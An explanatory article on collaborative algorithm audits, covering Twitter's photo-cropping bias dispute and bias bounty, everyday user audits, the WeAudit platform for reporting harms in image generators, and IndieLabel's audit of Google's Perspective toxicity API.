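# Collaborative algorithm audits: platforms that bring together data scientists and the people who contest their systems

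## What is a collaborative algorithm audit?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an algorithmic system does and whom it harms. The auditor usually gives the system chosen inputs and studies the outputs. In Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who co-wrote the book *Auditing AI*, describes the method as a way to learn how a system works "without direct access to the internals of that system". Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, found that people use the word more loosely, for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that inspect the code.

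An audit is collaborative when affected people and data scientists share the work of choosing its questions, running its tests or interpreting its results. People can be affected by a system's outputs without using the system, as when screening software rejects a job applicant. The data scientists may come from a university, a campaign group or the system owner, which is the company or public body that builds, buys or runs the system. A user auditor is someone without an auditor's training who tests a system and reports what they find. All of these people took part in the dispute over how Twitter cropped photographs, which began with a private test and ended with a public contest.

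### Twitter's image cropping, 2018 to 2021

In January 2018 Twitter (now X) started using a machine-learning model to crop the photographs in people's timelines. The model was trained on eye-tracking records, which show where people look first in a picture. It gave each point of a photograph a "saliency" score, and the software cropped the picture around the point with the highest score.

Twitter's staff had tested the model for bias before launch. They pasted two faces from different demographic groups into one image, in random order, and noted which face the top-scoring point landed on. They did this 200 times for each pairing (white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female) and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter did not publish the method until *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), in which it called the delay "an oversight". With only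 200 trials, chance alone can move a result by about seven percentage points either way, so a model that picked the white face 54% of the time would usually have passed.

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that Zoom had failed to recognise the face of a Black colleague. He attached a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's cropped preview showed only Madland, who is white. He flipped the image left to right and got the same result. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what followed. One user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he occupied. To test whether the model was responding to McConnell's red tie, the user swapped the two men's ties, and McConnell appeared again. Others varied the background, the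 contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineering lead joined in to explain that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

One participant pointed out that single tweets could not show a systematic pattern, so another user ran 92 trials with faces from a standard research collection. In contrast to the tweets, these trials found that the crop favoured Black faces over white ones on a plain white background.

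Twitter's own re-test appeared in May 2021. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records gender and ethnic group, and drew 10,000 random pairs for each comparison. That brought the margin of error down to one point. An even-handed model would pick each side half the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the departures from that half were:

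| Comparison | Group favoured | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

The gap was widest between white women and Black men, with the algorithm cropping to the white woman 63.5% of the time. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph alone instead of pasted beside another, the racial gap shrank among women and reversed among men. They suspect that contrast is the cause, though they call this explanation speculative. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Contrast would also explain the opposite result on a white background.

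The users' second complaint was that the software cropped women to their bodies. In the re-test, about three crops in a hundred missed the head, for men and women alike, mostly because the crop had centered on something like the number on a sports jersey. Outside researchers Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane found a much higher rate in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, with body-focused crops in 138 of 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events. Both teams found a similar cause, as logos behind the celebrities drew the crop much as the jersey numbers did. Their rates differ because the outside researchers chose the kind of photograph users had complained about.

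Yee and colleagues argued that evening out the percentages would not be enough, because a model with perfect parity would still determine how people appeared in their own posts. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs of standard shape uncropped in its iPhone and Android apps. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), published that September, a Twitter spokesperson called the model's retirement "a work in progress" and said that uncropped photographs had yet to reach the website.

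Kyra Yee also thought the re-test was too narrow, since it had reduced race to Black and white, and she wanted outsiders to be able to raise problems her team had not considered. Rumman Chowdhury, who directed the team, borrowed a method from computer security, where companies pay "bug bounties" to people who find flaws. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, Twitter (2021) offered the cropping model, its code and a scoring rubric to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a site that hosts bug bounties, and asked for evidence of harm. It offered five prizes, from $500 to $3,500. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize by showing that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other winners found that crops rarely included people in wheelchairs, and that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's own study had found a preference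 for white faces over Black ones, but it had not tested for age, weight, disability or language.

The entries were hard to score because people disagree about what counts as harm, whereas it is clear whether a security flaw lets an intruder in. The organisers created "honorable mentions" for entries that mattered but scored badly. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, liked much of the rubric but objected to the extra points for harms that affected more people. Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that this discourages researchers from studying problems that affect small groups, such as trans people, who may be harmed the most.

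### Contesting a decision and contesting a system

Madland could have cropped his screenshot by hand and reposted it, but that would have fixed only that one picture.

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a system, or one of its decisions, and get an answer. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, trace it to older rights of appeal against courts and administrations. Besides an explanation, people need a way to ask someone to intervene, and perhaps to admit a mistake and correct it. The researchers they review have set out the steps for contesting a single decision. The person is told about the decision and that they may contest it, receives an explanation, and then lodges a challenge, which triggers a review. A loan applicant whose challenge succeeds gets the loan, but the model that refused it stays the same.

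Contesting the system means disputing how it decides, or whether it should decide at all. People can do this before launch, when they can still question the assumptions and design choices, or afterwards, as Twitter's users did. They need evidence of a pattern, which one bad crop does not establish. Someone contesting a single decision needs evidence about that case. A four-point preference for white faces, for example, does not show whether skin colour decided the preview in the case of Madland's colleague. Audits mostly produce evidence of patterns, so they mostly serve people who contest the system.

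Hirsbrunner and colleagues cite the view that the operator of a system should have to show that a decision was fair, rather than leaving the person who challenges it to prove that it was unfair. In September 2020, Twitter's users produced the evidence of unfairness themselves, over a weekend and without pay.

### What ordinary users notice

Sample size partly explains why thousands of amateurs found something that Twitter's own test had missed, but Shen and colleagues think the problem is general. They define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate" problematic machine behaviour during ordinary use, and gathered 15 cases of it.

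On their account, formal audits miss harms partly because some appear only in settings that the testers did not foresee, and partly because the testers lack the background to recognise others. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning system, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A tester who read no Persian would have had no reason to look for the error that a computer engineer noticed in Google Translate, which turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon.

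Everyday audits tend to have four stages: someone notices a problem, tells others, works with them to form and test explanations, and may then get some remedy. Many stall before the end. In January 2019, well before Madland's tweet, a user pointed out that Twitter's cropping had cut off the heads of two women in a news photograph but kept those of two men. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect.

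Two disputes over ratings suggest that a bigger crowd does not necessarily make a better audit. From about 2011, small businesses on the review site Yelp suspected that its filter hid their favourable reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, watched what happened to reviews after sales calls and argued over rival explanations. Their numbers brought them a great deal of publicity, but their lawsuits failed and they never proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com discovered that the lowest possible marks in every category still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. They could talk to each other only in the text of their reviews, and hardly anyone outside noticed. But a researcher later confirmed their finding with a formal audit, and Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

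The evidence needed depends on the harm. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one instance was enough, because the software should never do that to anyone. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing. Comparison-based auditing covers claims such as the one about Twitter's crops, where people have to compare many cases to show that one group fares worse. Most users have no training in the statistics this takes, which is the best argument for bringing in data scientists. The 92 trials had statistical weaknesses too. With so few, the margin of error is about ten points, and a white background may have been enough to reverse the result.

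The 15 cases do not show how often users' suspicions are correct. Shen and colleagues found them by starting from well-known examples and searching news and social media, a method that finds audits that attracted attention. Such a search would rarely find suspicions that went nowhere or harms that nobody noticed. The researchers present the work as exploratory.

### Audits before algorithms

Researchers worked with aggrieved communities before the software existed. Vecchione and colleagues write that civic organisations in the United States worked with social scientists in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination. No civil-rights statute yet protected the people concerned, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, which required facts. In "community self-surveys", residents organised the study and did the interviews themselves, with training from researchers. Some groups later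 met the organisations they had audited to go through the findings.

In the 1970s the federal housing department paid for large audits in which people went through the process of looking for a home so that researchers could measure how much race affected their treatment. Community groups and local researchers carried out the audits together, and the results influenced federal policy.

Hiring researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in, say, the race that the applicant's name suggests. They did so because even well-matched testers differ in ways that a researcher cannot control, and because universities seldom rewarded the time that partnerships with communities took. In one famous example, researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, which a handful of people could manage. The new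 method gave researchers control and scale, but it no longer involved the people who faced the discrimination. It also left much of the hiring process unexamined. In a review of more than 100 such studies, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. An algorithm audit that uses automated fake accounts is based on the same method and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Two kinds of cooperation

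An audit can involve cooperation with the system's owner, with affected people, with both, or with neither. The owner cooperates by commissioning the audit, or at least by giving access and consent. Affected people cooperate by doing more than supplying the data.

| | Affected people take part | Affected people do not take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner cooperates** | Twitter's bias bounty, open to anyone | The audit of pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, by university researchers working with the company |
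| **Owner does not cooperate** | The Yelp businesses' tests of the review filter | Gender Shades, a study of how accurately commercial software classified faces of different genders and skin tones |

Real cases do not always fit neatly into these categories. Joy Buolamwini began the work that led to Gender Shades after face-analysis software failed to detect her face, so she was both auditor and affected person, but the study was a formal measurement with no wider participation. Twitter's bounty was open to anyone, but in practice entrants needed to know how to work with a machine-learning model, which would have excluded most of the people in the photos Twitter cropped.

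The word "collaborative" can describe cooperation with the company that runs a system or with the people the system affects. A company that gives auditors access may call the audit collaborative even if nobody affected by the system took part. Uber drivers who pooled their trip records with researchers also took part in a collaborative audit, though Uber was not a partner. An older classification, which Shen and colleagues take up, uses the word in a third way. It includes "crowdsourced/collaborative" audits, in which researchers hire online workers for small tasks. Those workers need not have a stake in the system, and they have no say in the audit's questions.

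### What makes something a platform

People who are willing to cooperate can run a collaborative audit by email, but a platform gives them a shared place to do it. The platform needs to let them test the system, report their findings on a form, discuss and check one another's reports, and reach someone who can act on them.

In September 2020, Twitter served as an audit platform by accident. People could test the cropping by posting a picture and discuss the result in the replies, and the company's engineers were reading. But there was no common form for reports, and nobody was responsible for tracking which explanations users had already ruled out. Shen and colleagues found that gap in all four of the cases they studied closely, and suggest giving some participants the role of "synthesizer". The bounty gave participants a rubric for their reports and judges who had to read them. Booking.com's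 guests could test the system and report problems to a limited extent, but they had no way to share findings with each other. Yelp's businesses had a forum but no way to reach anyone who would change the filter.

Yelp owned that forum, and a company that hosts discussion of its own faults can also suppress it. Shen and colleagues expect some auditors to prefer a separate site, though a new site must attract enough people to be useful. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attempted to create one with WeAudit, which they built for testing AI image generators.

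## How does a platform turn an objection into a report developers can use?

WeAudit is a website where people type descriptions into an image generator and report anything that seems harmful in the resulting pictures. Deng et al. (2025) connected it to Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model released in 2022. Before building the site, they watched people try the same kind of audit with much simpler materials and noted where people got stuck.

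The people reviewing generated pictures all had trouble saying what the problem was, and a developer can do very little with a complaint that the pictures look wrong. Twitter's users could point to a face that the software had cut out. But a generated picture has hundreds of details and no original photograph to compare it with, so someone may feel sure that it is offensive without knowing which part makes it so. One person compared the pictures for "Rich People" and "Poor People" and noticed that the poor people all dressed in the same style, but could not explain why that was a problem.

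### What users and developers asked for

These early sessions belonged to a formative study, the research that designers do before they settle on a design. Eleven users audited an image generator while saying their thoughts aloud. They had a list of harm categories, a sample report and some examples from other people to help them. The researchers also spoke to seven practitioners, people who develop or evaluate AI products for companies. They drew six design goals from the two groups:

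1. Help people try out prompts and inspect the results.
2. Encourage them to draw on their own experiences and identities.
3. Give them enough help to get started without pushing them in narrow directions.
4. Structure the report so that developers can see what to act on.
5. Let people discuss harms, and possible remedies, with each other.
6. Check reports carefully without silencing minorities.

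Five of the seven practitioners said that a key reason to involve users was to cover their own teams' blind spots, which their teams were struggling to do. One team had set up a meeting just to work out how to bring users' identities into its audits. Some users did not think about their own lives until the researchers told them to. The sessions suggest that people from an affected group may need prompting before they audit as members of that group.

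Several users asked the researchers what information would be useful. The practitioners wanted to know what the person had seen in the picture, why it might be harmful, and to whom. They also wanted to know about the person reporting. All seven thought that knowing whether a report's author came from a marginalised group would help them prioritise.

Both users and practitioners also wanted users to discuss their views with each other. One user typed "fashion" and could imagine three reactions to the result: that it did show fashion, that all the women were white, or that the women looked unhealthy. They wanted to hear from people who saw it differently. One practitioner ran focus groups of four to six people because one person's story reminds another of something similar. Another practitioner's team had asked users to rate a chatbot's bias numerically and did not know what to do when the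 ratings conflicted. An average would have hidden the disagreement, so the team was looking for ways to put users who disagreed in touch with each other.

### Guiding people without steering them

The third goal is the hardest to meet because people who have never audited anything need examples, but examples also influence what they look for. Two of the 11 users read only the first few examples and then wrote prompts that were largely variations on them. Another user worried that if people felt they had to fit their answers into the list of harm categories, it would "stifle their creativity". One practitioner had found at work that a small, fixed set of examples produced audits that resembled them.

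Developers can already test for the harms they know about, so companies want outsiders to find others. One practitioner said that a good user audit should be "independent from what developers already know", and a user who copies an expert's example gives the developer very little new information. Twitter's bounty was useful because entrants looked for harms the company had not tested for.

WeAudit's designers dropped the list of categories, which had distracted people from the task, and replaced it with 50 worked examples from experts' past audits. An auditor who clicks on "Prompt Examples for Inspiration" gets three at random and can ask for more. Each includes the prompts, the pictures and a short explanation of the harm. One example uses the prompts "A politician giving a speech" and "A politician's secretary giving a speech", with a note that the model links the secretary with women and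 with an unprofessional hairstyle. The auditor is then invited to think of prompts that could cause similar harm to "you and people you care about".

Two other features steer people away from topics that others have covered. After an auditor files a report under a tag such as "race", the site prioritizes examples with different tags. A button labelled "What are other users auditing?" opens a chart that shows the groups and harms reported so far and marks the ones that few people have explored.

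The designers could vary which examples people saw, but all 50 still came from experts. Only the sentence at the end of each example, which invites people to think about their own lives, is meant to take them beyond what experts have found. Later work gives some reason to doubt that such measures solve the problem. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a successor to WeAudit in which AI agents suggest what to try. Of 71 students, 24 said the suggestions led them to ideas they might not have had. Six described the opposite effect, and one of them noticed that the prompts they wrote themselves had begun to follow the style of the suggestions. The suggestions can have either effect, depending on whether someone already has an idea of their own.

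### From a first prompt to a finished report

Deng et al. divide an audit into six activities (explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify) arranged in two overlapping loops. The first loop, Investigate, is mostly solitary, and the second, Deliberate, involves other people. Reflecting and reporting belong to both, since a written report gives other people something to discuss, and the report's author may go back and try new prompts in response to their comments. The scheme borrows from a model of intelligence analysis in which analysts gather evidence, form a hypothesis and then look for more evidence.

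Auditors explore by trying prompts, and can use the worked examples if they are short of ideas. To inspect the results, they can switch from one prompt to two and see both sets of pictures side by side. The designers added this comparison partly because research on concept learning suggests that people notice a feature more easily when they see it contrasted with something else. Expert audits had also found that a small change of wording can alter the gender or race of the people shown, or the quality of the images. A sidebar keeps every earlier prompt with its pictures, so auditors can return to any of them and try a variation.

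The side-by-side view suits comparison-based auditing, because a picture of a badly dressed man isn't evidence of bias until a second prompt produces well-dressed men. But it can also mislead. If a model draws women and men equally often for some occupation, a set of four pictures will still contain only men one time in 16. People who try dozens of prompts and report the most striking pairs will find some differences that are due to chance, as Twitter's users might have done with single tweets.

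The platform has no separate page for reflecting. Auditors reflect when they look at the two sets of pictures and ask what the pictures would mean to someone they know, and they must then give an answer in response to the questions on the report form.

### The report form

Most companies give their users a much cruder tool. The Block Center for Technology and Society's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*, an interview with WeAudit co-creator Motahhare Eslami, makes the comparison with ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down records that someone was unhappy but not why. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, channels for more serious complaints range from highly structured forms to open email inboxes, and even experienced researchers have trouble working out where to send a report.

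WeAudit's form has three main questions. The auditor first describes what they observed in the pictures, then answers "Why do you think this could be harmful, and to whom?" Last, they describe what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

The designers included the third question, which asks for a fix, because people often reveal what bothered them when they describe what they would have preferred. They did not expect practitioners to carry out the suggestions. Someone who objects to the pictures of poor people might want them to wear a wider range of clothes, want some of them to be smiling, or think the model should not draw "poor people" at all. These are three different complaints, but all of them could produce the same answer to the first question.

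The auditor also chooses or creates tags for the type of harm and the group affected, and can add further comments. Three boxes provide context on whether the report includes violent or graphic pictures, bears on the auditor's own identity, or is about people the auditor knows of. After submitting, the auditor can click on the pictures that best show the problem to mark them with a yellow border. The site stores all the pictures. Image generators usually return something different each time, so a developer who reran the prompt might never see the picture that caused the complaint.

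One student who used the site compared the results for "Indian people" and "Pakistani people" and judged the difference "unfair for people like me who come from Pakistan". That might have been the whole complaint in a tweet, but on the form it answers only the second question, by identifying who is harmed and showing that the student is one of them. The first question requires the student to say what differed between the two sets of pictures, which a reader can then check against the pictures. The answer to the third distinguishes two possible objections. If the student wants the pictures of Pakistanis to look like the current ones of Indians, the complaint is about unequal treatment. If the student wants both sets to change, the complaint is about how the model draws South Asians in general.

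The menus offer "national origins" as an affected group and "stereotyping social groups" as a type of harm, so a developer could find this report along with similar ones. The developer could also run the two exact prompts a few hundred times each to determine whether the difference is systematic, which the student could not have established from one comparison. Twitter's users likewise raised a suspicion that the company then had to test.

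### Checking reports when nobody has the right answer

In the discuss stage, reports go to a forum where other people can read them, browse by tag and comment. The more formal verify stage came from the practitioners, who expected far more reports than they could read and wanted to pick out the useful ones.

Companies that pay crowd workers to label pictures of cats and dogs can include some they have already labelled, and drop the workers who get those wrong. Companies can't check audit reports this way because, as one practitioner explained, everything users find is new to the company as well. Taking a vote is also risky, because a report that nobody else agrees with may be mistaken or may come from the only person in the group who could recognise the harm.

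Deng et al. settled on four criteria for verifying reports: clarity, harmfulness, relevance and reasonableness. A verifier first says whether the report's language is clear, then whether they can understand why its author finds the behaviour harmful. If they can't, they must say whether the problem is bad writing, reasoning that is hard to follow, or a description that does not match the pictures.

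The wording of the second question is meant to protect minority views, since verifiers do not have to share the objection. A person with no connection to Pakistan, who would not have noticed anything odd in the pictures, can still say that the student's reasoning makes sense. The list of reasons also helps developers, because a badly written report may need only a rewrite, while one that does not match its pictures has probably misdescribed them.

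A report can pass this test and still be wrong about the model. A well-written account of a chance difference between two small sets of pictures would presumably do well, because verifiers judge the report without rerunning the prompts. Verification identifies intelligible reports, but developers still have to test whether the pattern is real.

### What happened when students used it

Deng et al. tested the system over several weeks with 45 students, who filed 164 reports. In 74% of the reports, the student had compared two prompts. The site opens with a single prompt, so these students had to switch to the comparison view. They may have found it useful, or they may have been following the worked examples, some of which are comparisons.

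The forum was less active. The students wrote 62 comments on the 164 reports, so at least 102 reports had none. Most reports therefore didn't get the discussion that both users and practitioners had asked for. A larger public site might get comments on a larger share of its reports, though its users would also have more reports to read.

Students who looked at more worked examples also reported problems at a higher rate. The correlation was 0.769, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 45 students, chance would very rarely produce a figure that high. But the correlation doesn't show that the examples caused the reports, because a conscientious student would probably have done more of both anyway. Filing reports could also have led students to read more examples, since a student who has just filed one and wants a new topic has a good reason to open the examples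 again, especially as the site then favours different tags. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to hide the examples from a random half of the students. Even if the examples did lead to more reports, the extra ones might have been copies of the kind that worried the practitioners.

To verify the reports, the researchers recruited 84 people through Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Average agreement was 80.35%, which is encouraging because the students who filled in the form were beginners and the verifiers had not seen them at work. A few reports, though, made sense to the researchers but not to most of the verifiers.

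These few reports pose the biggest problem for using verification as a filter. The researchers had spent a long time reading such reports and may have filled in gaps that a newcomer could not, in which case the verifiers were right that the writing was unclear. Some reports may also have depended on knowledge that most verifiers lacked, as with the mistranslated Persian condolences that only a reader of Persian would have caught. A company that discarded everything below 50% would lose both kinds. It would be safer to send a low-scoring report back to its author with the verifiers' reasons, or to have someone familiar with the affected group read it. Deng et al. suggest that the forum could help with verification, and that auditors on a full public site could check one another's reports, but this would leave open whose judgement should prevail when they disagree.

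### Would a developer use the reports?

The researchers then interviewed ten practitioners about the results. According to a later summary by Park and colleagues, the practitioners found the reports actionable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations. Four of WeAudit's creators also worked on that later paper, so the summary is not independent.

The practitioners' answers are the most direct evidence that the form does what its designers intended, but this evidence is limited because the reports were about Stable Diffusion, which was not the practitioners' own system. It is easy to call a report actionable when someone else would have to act on it. Nobody's release date depended on the answer, and nobody had to find an engineer to work on the Pakistani pictures or explain to a manager why the problem had gone unnoticed. The interviews show that professionals could understand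 the reports and imagine using them, which is useful to know given how the early sessions had gone, but they don't show whether practitioners have the power to make changes.

The study also had no control group of students who did the same audit using a plain text box, so it can't show how much the form, the examples or the comparison view contributed. The early sessions suggest that 45 students with several weeks and only a text box would have written noticeably worse reports, since people in those sessions struggled to express themselves without a form. But those sessions involved only 11 people and used rougher materials.

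Later tools have had stricter tests. In *Vipera*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared versions of another image-auditing tool with a baseline, and people who used the guided versions came up with more criteria for judging the pictures. Park and colleagues had each of their 71 students work both with and without the AI agents. These experiments support the idea that guidance changes what auditors do, but they can't supply the missing evidence for WeAudit because they tested different features.

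Park and colleagues' results suggest that a form alone may not be enough to produce a useful report. When their students had no AI help, the median report was 16 words long, barely enough to answer one of WeAudit's three questions. The students had only 12 minutes for the whole task and were testing a shopping assistant, so people with more time and a personal grievance might well write more. But earlier research cited by Park and colleagues found that auditors sometimes leave out valid findings because writing reports is tedious, so adding questions to make reports more useful to developers can also discourage volunteers from finishing them.

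The students were a sensible stand-in for people without training in audits, and some of them, like the Pakistani student, had a personal stake in what they found. But they were taking part in a study, whereas someone who comes across an offensive picture while making a birthday card has to decide whether to look for an audit site, and then whether to spend ten minutes filling in a form. Deng et al. show that people can produce useful reports once they are on the site and have agreed to try, but their study could not measure how many would turn up on their own.

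*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) credits WeAudit with letting people report harms in ways that practitioners can act on, but adds that user audits often aim to give developers technical advice and do nothing to prevent the harm or change the output for the user at the time. The student who compared the two prompts helped document a problem for whoever maintains the model, but the next person to type "Pakistani people" into Stable Diffusion 2.0 would still get the same kind of picture.

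## How can a platform test more than its volunteers have time to check?

WeAudit's students filed 164 reports about a system that draws a picture of almost anything a person types. Volunteers can check only a tiny part of what such a system can produce, and a small sample will often miss rare faults. For example, if a fault affects one in 500 of a chatbot's answers, someone who checks 100 answers has about an 80% chance of missing it.

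Systems that sort things have the same problem. To find out whether a comment filter treats a subject fairly, a volunteer would have to judge thousands of comments. Judging 5,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours.

Researchers have tried asking volunteers for a few judgements each and using statistics to predict the rest. They have also tried giving volunteers AI assistants that suggest tests, look for failures and write up the results. Both methods leave much of the audit to a machine, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result reflects the volunteers' own views.

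### Twenty ratings instead of thousands

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues used the statistical approach in a web tool called IndieLabel. They tried it on Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), publishers such as The New York Times and El País used Perspective in various ways, including to send comments to a human moderator or reject them automatically. A biased score could therefore keep a comment off a newspaper's website before anyone there had read it.

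The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool picks comments from across the range of toxicity, including extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic, where a small difference of opinion can decide what happens to a comment. The tool then builds a model in about 30 seconds that predicts how this auditor would rate thousands of other comments.

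Next, the auditor chooses a topic from a menu or creates one. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree or disagree with the auditor's predicted ratings. The auditor can open the disputed comments, select examples for a report and note why each one is or isn't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

IndieLabel uses the auditor's views as the standard for judging the model, whereas developers usually treat the model as the standard and ask users what they think of it. In the code that Lam published as *indie-label*, the ratings predicted for the auditor are the "true" values, and the program calculates Perspective's error against them.

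### How the prediction works

IndieLabel uses collaborative filtering, a method also used to recommend films. It predicts what someone will think of an item from the ratings of people with similar opinions, so it needs each person's individual ratings. Developers of a toxicity filter usually have several people rate each comment and then combine the ratings into one label. Lam, Gordon and colleagues instead used the separate ratings, called disaggregated data, which would show, for example, that one rater found a comment harmless and another found it vile.

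The data is a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each comment. Most of the cells are empty because each rater saw only some of the comments. IndieLabel adds a row for the auditor, who fills in about 20 cells, and estimates the rest.

Lam's code does this by matrix factorisation, which describes every rater and every comment with a list of numbers called features. In an example from University of Washington lecture slides, a film's features might measure how much action or romance it contains, and a viewer's features how much they like each. The program predicts a rating by multiplying each pair of matching features and adding up the results. It finds the features itself by adjusting them until its predictions come close to the ratings it already has.

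Some raters are stricter than others, and some comments are worse than others. The routine in Lam's code, called SVD, comes from a software library named Surprise, and its default formula allows for both:

r̂<sub>ui</sub> = μ + b<sub>u</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>

Here r̂<sub>ui</sub> is auditor u's predicted rating of comment i, and μ is the average of all known ratings. b<sub>u</sub> measures how far above or below average this auditor tends to rate, and b<sub>i</sub> does the same for the comment. The lists p<sub>u</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> hold the features of the auditor and the comment. Ratings run from 0 to 4.

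An invented example with two features shows how a prediction can differ from the system's score. Suppose the first feature measures crude language and the second measures polite contempt for a group. The auditor's values for these features are −0.5 and 1.5, so crude words bother the auditor less than they bother most raters, and polite contempt bothers the auditor much more.

One commenter politely writes that people with a mental illness make bad neighbours. The comment's features are 0.1 and 1.2, so the last term of the formula is (−0.5 × 0.1) + (1.5 × 1.2) = 1.75. In another comment, a gay man cheerfully uses a reclaimed slur about himself. That comment's features are 1.4 and 0.1, so the last term is (−0.5 × 1.4) + (1.5 × 0.1) = −0.55.

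| | Polite contempt | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings (μ) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Auditor's strictness (b<sub>u</sub>) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Comment's usual rating, relative to average (b<sub>i</sub>) | −0.30 | +0.60 |
| Match between auditor and comment (p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>) | +1.75 | −0.55 |
| **Predicted rating** | **3.15** | **1.75** |
| System's score, on the same scale | 1.10 | 3.30 |

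The tool would show the auditor the first comment as probably under-flagged by the system and the second as probably over-flagged, though the auditor had rated neither. A real model has many more features, and they aren't named.

### What 17 people found

Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective. Experts had already examined it several times, so the researchers could compare their results with earlier findings. According to *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, the earlier work found that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text containing racial or gender identity terms and to phrases associated with African American English.

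The 17 participants found some problems that formal audits had already identified and two that had received little attention. Perspective under-flagged veiled hate speech that perpetuates stigma, and it over-flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Stanford HAI adds that it over-flagged comments on sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault, though experts already knew of a similar problem with race.

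An expert can test for bias by inserting identity terms into standard sentences, but would need to know how a group's members joke with each other to think of testing a slur they use affectionately.

Some participants thought a slur for people with an intellectual disability was a problem only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it gone from their community altogether. No single score for the word can satisfy both groups. IndieLabel builds a separate model for each auditor, which keeps the two standards apart, and Lam hopes developers who see both will choose deliberately between them.

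Seventeen people are enough to show that non-experts can find new problems in a system experts have studied, but too few to show how many problems a larger group would find or how often a suspicion would be wrong.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit group, later helped put IndieLabel online for anyone to use, and reports go to the alliance's public database of AI flaws. For each example comment, the report includes Perspective's score, the auditor's predicted rating and the auditor's own decision. A developer can see that a person has read the comment and agrees that the score is wrong. But any claim about the topic as a whole depends on predictions for comments the auditor has never read. The auditor could check such a claim by rating 20 more comments, drawn at random from the topic, to see whether the gap between their ratings and Perspective's scores remains.

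### When the prediction fails

Collaborative filtering predicts poorly for people who are unlike the other raters. Suppose a comment contains an insult that only members of a small religious minority would recognise, and Perspective gives it a low score. If none of the people who rated the comment belonged to that minority, all its ratings will be low, like those of a harmless remark. The model will then predict that an auditor from the minority would also find it harmless, so the tool will detect no disagreement with Perspective and won't flag the comment for the auditor.

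Even large sets of ratings can have this gap. If a group makes up 1% of raters and each comment has five ratings, about 95% of comments will have no rating from that group. The method therefore works worst for the people user audits most need to hear from, who can see a harm that hardly anyone else can.

The auditor's own 20 ratings can only partly make up for this. They should show whether the auditor is generally strict or lenient, but much less about what the auditor thinks of a particular subject, especially if none of the 20 comments touches on it. An auditor can improve the predictions by rating more comments on the topic that concerns them, but they first have to suspect a problem with that topic.

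It may also be hard to tell when the predictions are poor. Lam's code builds the model from three-quarters of an auditor's ratings and sets aside the rest, five out of 20, to test it. It then pools those five with ratings set aside from other people before it calculates the error. If the other people's ratings greatly outnumber the five, the error mostly measures how well the model predicts everyone else, so it could be low even when the model predicts poorly for an auditor with unusual views.

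Lam's code can also select raters by gender, race, politics, the importance of religion in their lives, or whether they are LGBTQ, and build a model from the median of their ratings. This would help a group that has enough raters. But a median hides disagreement within the group, such as the dispute over the disability slur, and the method can't represent a group with no raters.

A company may have kept only one combined label for each comment, or may refuse to share the separate ratings. Stanford HAI suggests that an independent platform could still host the audit if it first obtained a suitable dataset. It could pay people to rate a few thousand comments and recruit extra raters from the groups it expected the system to harm. That would cost money, and the auditors would have to rely on public pressure to get anything changed.

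### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, IndieLabel's test case, is due to close on 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help from the service in moving to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the API the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research on language, social media and AI models, and document how heavily those fields came to depend on one company's product.

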